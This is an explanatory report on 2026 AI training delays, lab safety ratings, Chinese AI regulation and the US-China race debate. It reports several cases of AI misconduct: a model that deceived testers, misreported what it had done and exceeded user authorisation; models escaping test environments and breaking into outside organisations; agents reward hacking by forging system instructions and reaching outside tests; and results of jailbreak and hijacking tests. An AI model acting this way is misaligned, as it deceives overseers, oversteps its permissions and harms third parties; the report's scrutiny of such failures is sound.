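On September 28, while training was still on hold, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The timing was bad for business because Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference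 was about to start. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, so it didn't lose all the work.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second. The cancellation had left customers waiting a few weeks longer than planned for a better model.

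Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and suggests that a steadier pace might have been no slower overall. If so, haste caused much of the delay. A developer that secured its test environments first would have needed some weeks to do so, but might have avoided both forced pauses.

### Anthropic's delay without an accident

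After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. 千龙网 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused training it considered non-essential.

The delay Amodei announced on November 30 was different because no particular incident caused it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

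Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while tests continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* describes a further experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next ones. Smaller research projects continue.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has modelled how much time these measures gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect can be this small because research and development continue during the delay, and Anthropic can use any better methods it has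 found by the time the run starts in January.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to one model after another. Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. If it kept the wait in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later, according to estimates by Lifland's group. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges.

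Amodei is measuring how late a release is, while Lifland is measuring how much capability Anthropic loses. A particular Claude model may well reach customers six weeks late, which matters to a company whose rivals release something every month. But if Lifland's model is right, Anthropic's loss in capability is about 1% of a seven-month lead over China. Even the full six weeks would be only a fifth of that lead.

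### Google's autumn

Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still hadn't released it in early September, when the company's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) quotes Meta's AI chief as saying "gemini who?" after Meta's new model passed all of Google's.

Google then released four models in seven weeks. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the index on October 28, when only selected users had access to it. Google held first place for 12 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Gemini 4 Neon followed on November 18. It scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. In early December, Fable 5.2 was still first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Neon third.

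Google had planned its rise before OpenAI's pauses. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported in the summer that Gemini 4 was already in pretraining and that Google intended to release models almost monthly. OpenAI's cancellation probably only helped Google reach first place sooner, or hold it a little longer.

On September 18 Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU. Google still released its four models that autumn. A company that paused after such an accident therefore had at least one rival that kept releasing models very quickly after a similar one.

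### American and foreign gains

The table compares the main cases. "Who gained" means the developers that moved ahead or came closer during the delay, whether or not the delay was the reason.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Who gained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | LaMDA chatbot | About two years | OpenAI | Top model by November 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | First Claude | More than six months | OpenAI | More revenue than OpenAI by mid-2026 |
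| Anthropic, April 2026 | Public access to models as strong as Mythos | Nine weeks | OpenAI, Alibaba | Fable 5 in June |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic | Joint first in September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its best models; GPT-6.1 Astra | 11 days; a few weeks | Google, Moonshot | Second in November |
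| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Nobody by early December | Too early to say |

American companies usually gained the most from delays, if Google DeepMind counts as one of them. The main foreign gain was Moonshot's. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on October 23 and scored two points higher on the Artificial Analysis index than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had in September. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and had nothing newer to offer until November, so for a few weeks a Chinese model ranked above OpenAI's best on this index.

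The cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and Anthropic had cancelled nothing that month. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on September 1, so the model was more than seven weeks old when Moonshot passed it. Anthropic moved ahead of Kimi again in November with Fable 5.2.

Other Chinese companies didn't reach the top either, despite releasing 16 models in September. The two best Chinese open-weight models scored between 42 and 47 on that month's index, compared with 53 for the leaders. The gap between the countries in late 2026 also depended on American efforts against distillation and the new limits on renting chips, so it is even harder to isolate the effect of a pause lasting days or weeks.

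### Why longer delays could cost more

These delays are a poor guide to the slowdown Amodei wants, which would last a year or two. The longest delay in 2026 lasted nine weeks and restricted access to a model that Anthropic kept using itself. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled less than a month, apart from the largest run. All but the lowest estimates of China's lag are longer than that, so a Chinese company would have needed an unusual leap to overtake during the pause itself.

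The harm to a developer may also grow faster than the length of the delay. In a short pause, researchers can prepare experiments, repair their systems or switch to other models, as they did at OpenAI. After six months they would start to run out of such work if the restrictions covered every advanced model. Customers who tolerate a few weeks without a new release might sign long contracts with a competitor during a longer delay. There have been few delays, and none since 2023 has lasted more than nine weeks, so nobody can say when the harm would start to grow faster.

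OpenAI's pauses are especially hard to interpret because they followed accidents. The company had to repair its security after July, so its work would have been disrupted that summer even without the pauses. A planned delay could set a developer back less, because the developer can choose a convenient time, or more, because it gives up time it would otherwise have used well. Anthropic's delay is the only planned pause in frontier training among these cases, and its effect won't be clear until the delayed model, or a rival's response to it, comes out in 2027.

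### Delay as a commercial tactic

Some critics doubt that safety is the real reason for the delays. Siegler lists three cynical explanations: the leading companies want to stop competitors from following them, to cut runaway spending before selling shares to the public, or to hide a shortage of compute. Siegler also acknowledges that they may simply be afraid of what they are building.

The drawbridge theory fits the companies' proposals for regulation better than it fits the delays. Expensive compulsory tests could burden a smaller competitor, but a company that postpones its own model helps that competitor. In the summer, both companies may have wanted to save money before a stock market listing, but that doesn't explain Anthropic's November delay, which came 11 days after a share sale that raised $81 billion. A shortage of compute is harder to rule out, because OpenAI quickly found other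 uses for the chips it had taken from Astra, as a company short of chips would.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against a purely commercial motive. OpenAI gave up a planned product just before its own conference, on the day its main rival launched one, and told the public that its own product was deceptive. However, selling a deceptive agent to businesses could have harmed OpenAI more, so it may have acted out of both caution and self-interest.

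Mowshowitz takes a similarly mixed view of Anthropic. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Lifland criticizes the company for giving up too little. His group wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced its six-week delay, so investors didn't treat the delay as a sacrifice. They may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents or concluded that six weeks would make little difference, but one day's trading isn't enough to tell which. An extension in January would cost Anthropic more, so it would be stronger evidence of its motives.

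## How careful developers outside the United States are

People who argue against slowing down assume that whoever overtakes a careful developer will be less careful. Chinese companies publish fewer safety rules and test results than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the most serious known accidents of 2026 happened at American companies, and at least one American developer has lower safety ratings than some Chinese ones.

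### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent every company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in four of the areas.

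| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
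| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, less than a third of Anthropic's score. But Zhipu and Alibaba score higher than xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and France's Mistral has the lowest score. Zhipu, DeepSeek and xAI all had better grades six months earlier.

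These grades depend on openness as well as care, so a secretive company with thorough tests would do badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the questionnaire, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which doesn't measure how the company tests its models.

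The "current harms" grade depends more on measured behaviour, because it includes models' results on standard safety tests. On this grade, Zhipu and Alibaba come just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta and xAI. Zhipu and Alibaba both get an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers.

The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. Moonshot has had the strongest Chinese model for most of the time since July 2026, which makes it the company most likely to overtake American developers.

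### What companies do before a release

None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) has published a safety framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers from several countries promised to write one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The index reported that Zhipu was working on a plan for existential risk. Six months later the company still had an F in that area, and the reviewers described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

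A missing framework matters less if the published ones don't bind anyone. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Even so, a published framework gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. METR could check Anthropic's claims about automated research only because Anthropic had set itself a threshold.

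In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote a detailed framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The lab also published results from its own tests for these risks. No Chinese company close to the frontier has done anything as thorough in public.

Chinese companies release models sooner after finishing them than American companies do, according to ChinaTalk, so they have less time for testing. But unreleased models can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an OpenAI prototype that had not been released.

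Chinese developers' safety practices changed noticeably in the second half of 2026. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. Before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it ran security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Yet Anthropic says that Zhipu had tried to copy Claude's hacking skills for the same model, so Zhipu seems to have wanted both the hacking ability and some protection against it.

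Few companies say how many people work on safety, which makes staffing hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute describes two layers of safety staff at Alibaba, one in the team that builds Qwen and one in the group's security department. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that ByteDance set up a new safety department in the autumn.

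### How well Chinese safeguards work

In 2025, government testers at CAISI tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With publicly available jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden tasks in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

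Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, where CAISI didn't say that the purpose was criminal. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

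The same tests measured resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It withstood tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

CAISI tested American models with their developers' extra filters, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu adds to its service. Zhipu's paying customers may therefore meet stronger safeguards than CAISI tested. The comparison is still fair for misuse, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it as CAISI did.

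Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 and no more likely to refuse to carry out attacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in their tests. They concluded that it could break into small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to break into. They published these results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, and Moonshot still released the weights.

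Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold. Better refusals would do little to prevent loss of control, since an agent can go beyond its instructions without receiving a harmful request.

### Accidents, and who hears about them

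In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped test environments or broke into other organisations' systems. No Chinese company's model is known to have made a comparable attack on an outsider. Colville searched the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and found many smaller incidents, described in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Kimi K3 sometimes crashed Moonshot's systems during training. Agents from Xiaomi, Zhipu and DeepSeek used available network connections to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

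These are signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. The same tendency drove the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Alibaba tested its Qwen3.8 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its test environment to find answers, and Qwen3.8 tried too. Alibaba didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

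The best-known escape by a Chinese AI model was less dramatic than it first appeared. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reported in August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Colville, the American company that ran the test had misconfigured the environment, which let K3 reach a list of websites. K3 went straight to GitHub and did not attack anyone.

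Chinese companies may have avoided worse accidents because they are more careful, because their agents are weaker, or because they run fewer agents at once. They may also have had accidents that outsiders don't know about. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. US federal law has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either, but American companies published detailed accounts, and Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI did. A Chinese victim might not be free to do the same. Zhipu once kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

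The accidents are therefore strong evidence that American companies do not have their own models under control. The lack of publicly reported accidents at Chinese companies is much weaker evidence that they control theirs, because either good control or secrecy could explain it.

### What changes when the weights are public

A company that keeps its model closed can still watch for misuse, ban customers, add filters or withdraw the model after release. Governments can use this control too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. No government could have done that to an open-weight model like Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it. Users can also alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, so its developer has to take almost all precautions before release.

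A model's refusals give little protection if they are easy to remove, so the useful test is what the model can do without its safeguards. Some Chinese companies now leave hacking material out of the training data, which gives more protection because the model has less hacking ability to begin with. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good compromise but couldn't remove all the risk. Someone with enough data and chips could train the skills back in.

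The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. An open-weight developer can thus do harm without taking the lead, by making last spring's frontier abilities available to everyone. A pause by the American companies wouldn't make existing abilities widely available any sooner, and it might delay later ones if followers had less to copy.

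There are still good reasons to publish weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that start-ups, teachers and governments get tools they otherwise couldn't use, and that independent researchers can study the models directly. CAISI, for example, was able to download GLM-5.2 and test it without Zhipu's help. METR, by contrast, had to leave Anthropic's forecasts out of its published review. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond to the attack on it.

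Outside scrutiny has limits. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Scrutiny also comes too late to prevent a release, and the weights stay in circulation even if it finds problems.

For a dangerous enough model, that last point seems decisive. For weaker models, the benefits are large and the added risk is small, so a model's strength matters more than whether its developer believes in openness. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models without publishing tests comparable to those for a similarly capable model released weeks earlier. Their models may have been safe to release, but outsiders had to rely on the developers' judgment.

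### Chinese rules

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for political and social content. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and handled the first approvals. The approvals worked like licences at first and have since become more like registration. Companies must still run and submit a large set of tests, though almost all of the work concerns that content. Sheehan thinks the same system could handle hacking risks fairly smoothly if the government chose to use it for them.

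China relies mainly on guidance for severe risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework goes much further than the first on catastrophic risks and open-weight models. A third version followed in September 2026. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one proposed AI law, says that frontier rules don't require regular attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Zhang says they depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

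China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes two proposals by scholars, neither of which has legal force. One, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. The other, from Zhang, would put stricter controls on advanced AI systems and set out who is liable for harm. In Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argues that the government is now moving towards putting AI provisions in many laws instead of passing a single AI law. China could therefore adopt a binding rule on severe risks without a general AI law, and passing such a law would not guarantee that it included one.

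The strictest proposal so far came on October 16, 2026, when two ministries proposed banning exports of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that exporting the weights of any other frontier model would require a licence if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the top ten of a leaderboard. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both over the parameter threshold. Concordia AI doesn't expect the rules to end open-weight releases, and some licences may be automatic.

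An export ban would protect foreigners from Chinese models only as a side effect, and it wouldn't stop a company from building a dangerous model at home, but it would make an irreversible release less likely. In the Trivium China podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that a major security incident could turn Beijing against open weights altogether. She expects the government would then respond as it did to Covid-19, by closing itself off rather than sharing what had happened.

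### Rules in Europe, Britain and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test for severe risks and reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork but not from these extra duties.

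On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's last place in the safety index is based on evidence from before that date, so it is too early to call the law a failure. The Commission can fine a Chinese company or restrict its service in Europe, but it can't recall a model that Europeans have already downloaded.

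Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which has some of the best testers in the world, tests models with the developers' cooperation, or downloads them if the weights are public. It has no power to block a release.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to identify, assess and reduce the risks. This threshold is ten times the European one and probably more than any Korean developer has used, so the duty falls mainly on foreign companies with Korean customers. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

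### Who would take over the lead

If Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably pass it. Both score a little lower than Anthropic on safety, and all three have had serious accidents, so the loss of care would be small. The loss would be larger if xAI, a less careful developer that is also based in the United States, passed Anthropic instead.

If all the American companies stopped for long enough, a Chinese company would take the lead, most likely Moonshot or one of the richer groups. To judge how careful it would be, one should compare developers at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. Zhipu still had none in mid-2026, when its model was far stronger than anything Anthropic had in 2023. The Chinese companies are years behind on written rules and tests for dangerous abilities,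 much further behind than they are in capability.

Chinese developers' response to hacking looks better on the same comparison. Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could break into almost anything, and then restricted it. Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba began to limit their models' hacking abilities or withhold weights before any Chinese company had a model that capable. The Chinese government pressured them to do this, and it may care more about keeping such abilities to itself than about other countries' safety, but the models they released were less dangerous as a result.

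The assumption that a Chinese successor would be less careful than Anthropic is therefore probably right today, but it is less certain than people who rely on it suggest. Followers have also so far learned about new dangers from the leaders' accidents. Chinese companies, for example, could read about the attack on Hugging Face before their own agents were capable of a similar attack. A company that took the lead would have to find the next danger itself, and most Chinese developers have little experience of looking for new dangers.

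## How rivalry with China is used in the argument over slowing down

American politicians who oppose a slowdown object to China having the most powerful AI, however carefully its companies built it. They seldom discuss whether Chinese developers take fewer precautions, and evidence about safety practices therefore does little to answer their objection. Their argument depends on what China could do with a lead and how long the lead would last.

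### The case against slowing

President Trump treats the prize for winning at AI as huge and the danger as small. On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower progress, he wrote on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*. A day earlier he had told CBS News that the government could add guardrails, but that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen", as TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports.

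David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". According to Fox Business (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*), he was arguing against an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Sacks conceded that Claude Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to evidence of other problems.

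By Sacks's figures, a month's delay would use up between 11 and 17% of the American lead. Whether that is too much depends on what the lead is for. Amodei treats it as time American companies can spend on safety, while Sacks wants to keep all of it.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposes a compulsory slowdown but not a voluntary one. He told CNN that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us". Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that two days later he said the companies should slow down if they wanted to. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a slowdown that gave China the lead would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson may expect the companies to slow down only a little without a law, or to speed up again faster than Congress could repeal one.

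Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, said on September 8 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* adds that he believes even the large US defence budget would not protect the country in that case. A week later he told a House committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

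As a safeguard, Bessent wants companies to be liable for the harm their models cause. In FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he accuses them of wanting an exemption from liability along with a slowdown. Amodei had asked for something narrower, a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", though OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability. Liability works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. It would do less to deter disasters large enough to bankrupt the company, which are the main reason people want a slowdown.

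Some of the most vocal supporters of the race argument have also pushed for looser controls on chips. 80,000 Hours names Sacks, who worked in the White House to ease restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has called China "nanoseconds behind". Huang says that selling to China, which also benefits Nvidia, keeps Chinese developers using American technology. Supporting both the race argument and looser chip controls is inconsistent, which is a reason to question these men's motives, but it doesn't refute the argument. Other supporters, such as Bessent, want to keep advanced chips away from other countries.

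### What China could do with a lead

Amodei and his opponents in Washington agree that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei siding with Bessent and calling such a lead a grave danger to the world. Amodei expects projects associated with the Communist Party to risk losing control of their AI. If they kept control, he thinks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. So Amodei and Trump disagree mainly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up and how likely the other dangers of AI are.

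The economic worry is that a country that fails to build and adopt AI will lose productivity, markets and skilled workers. Avoiding these losses depends at least as much on adopting AI as on having the best model. If frontier development slowed, American businesses could keep adopting existing models, and most are still far from making full use of them.

People who fear authoritarian use of AI point out that a government with obedient AI systems would need fewer police officers, censors and soldiers who might refuse an order. But a government can watch and censor its own citizens with models that are six months or even two years old. An American pause would therefore make little difference to what the Chinese government can do at home. It could matter more abroad, where China would face other countries' defences.

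Some evidence supports the worry about influence. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that one way to win is to own the models everyone else builds on, and that China is already ahead in this. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China. Leavy fears that Amodei's plan, which calls for tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model, would rule out American open-weight models.

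Competition from China is a fair objection to some safety rules, but a weak one to a slowdown. China gained its position while American companies were developing AI at full speed, because its models are cheap and free to modify. An American company could compete with Qwen by publishing the weights of a model well behind its best one. Bessent favours more American open models for this reason.

### Behind on what, and for how long?

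Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he objects that Amodei's step from a Chinese lead to Chinese domination is "more asserted than demonstrated". He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He asks whether the advantage works outside tests, whether it is large enough to beat countermeasures, whether its owner can use it at scale, and whether it would outlast the next model release.

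His example of a lead that would matter is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect, stop or recover from. Drones are a worse example, because a better model doesn't produce them by itself. Someone still has to find the minerals, make the parts, build the factories and train the units that fly them. But China is very strong in manufacturing, so the United States may need better software to make up for having fewer factories.

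Which country is ahead in AI depends on what the user needs. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Stanford researcher Graham Webster proposes defining a country's lead as the tasks that a user can do only with that country's models. By that definition the United States has a lead, but so does China, because some users need a strong model that they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission. For example, a hospital that can't send patient records abroad might find the Chinese models ahead.

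The feared results differ a great deal in what they would require.

| Feared result | What China would need | Would a lead of a few months be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on American networks | Models that can beat American defences | Possibly, until the defenders caught up |
| Victory with AI-driven drones | Good models, factories, parts and trained units | Unlikely by itself |
| Tighter control of its own citizens | Models that it largely has already | No lead needed |
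| Influence over standards | Cheap models in wide use for years | Not by itself |
| Superintelligence before anyone else | AI that speeds up its own development | Possibly, if China kept control of it |

### If AI speeds up its own development

The best reply to Bauschard is that recursive self-improvement could make a short lead decisive. Leavy gives reaching superintelligence first as the other way to win. Suppose a Chinese company is one month ahead of its American rival when AI takes over its research and makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival gets the same boost a month later, the Chinese company has made ten months' worth of progress at the old pace. If progress became a hundred times as fast, it would have made more than eight years' worth.

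This answers Bauschard's question about how large a lead could be, but not his question about what the lead could be used for. The Chinese company would have a month before its rival began to progress as fast. That might be long enough to break into computer networks, including the rival's, and disrupt the rival's research. It is far too short to build a fleet of drones, unless the AI could also speed up factories.

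Bauschard also doubts, as Rendall and colleagues do, that anyone would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape its makers' control and then assuming, whenever China comes up, that it will obey them. Amodei does mention the risk of losing control, but the criticism applies fully to Trump's slogan. Very fast progress would make a month's lead valuable, but it would also leave less time to find out whether the AI was safe. Anyone who expects such progress therefore has more reason both to hurry and to be careful, unless they are confident that AI will be easy to control.

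### How far ahead is far enough?

Zilan Qian, a GovAI researcher, heard repeatedly in Washington that stricter export controls and less distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks this is because people add other worries to the gap between models. They believe China has more talent, electricity and data, and is better at selling AI, spreading open-weight models and getting people to use them. Qian calls this set of worries the "but China" bundle. If someone shows that Chinese models are months behind, people worry about power stations or engineers instead, so a bigger lead in models never removes the worry. In Qian's view, people mistake plans for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and single cases for the general picture.

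China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, though less per person, and Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply. Qian mainly argues that power is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks.

More electricity would hardly help China until it had many more chips. The top of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute is 2.8 million H100s. At a generous two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these would need about 5.6 gigawatts, less than 0.3% of the nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity that China has added since 2020. Less efficient Chinese chips need more power, and solar and wind farms run only part of the time, but the margin is wide enough to cover both.

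Electricity may be a more important American weakness. Local opposition to data centres, which Trump and Bessent have complained about, could slow the growth of compute in the United States. But slower AI research wouldn't make that problem worse.

The claim that China has an advantage in data rests on its surveillance system and its government's view of data as a national asset. Pretraining does require huge amounts of raw text, but Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so Chinese companies train mostly on the same Western pages as American ones. Much of what Chinese people write is on platforms such as WeChat that keep other companies' software out. WeChat's owner, Tencent, might gain something from this, but Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another.

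Pretraining on raw text also takes up a shrinking share of developers' compute. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Qian cites, it took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was on course for 7% by late 2026. Most of the rest now goes to later training, which needs specialised tasks and worked examples. Shares of compute don't measure how much the data matters, since every model still needs pretraining, but it is hard to see how footage from street cameras would teach a model to write software or do research.

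Of the claims about competition from China, the one about adoption is the most accurate. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that technology executives and investors at a summit in Shenzhen said China was better than the United States at getting AI applications to ordinary users. Wide use brings in money and shows developers what to fix, but it doesn't supply the chips for a frontier model, and the same executives said that China still lagged in computing power.

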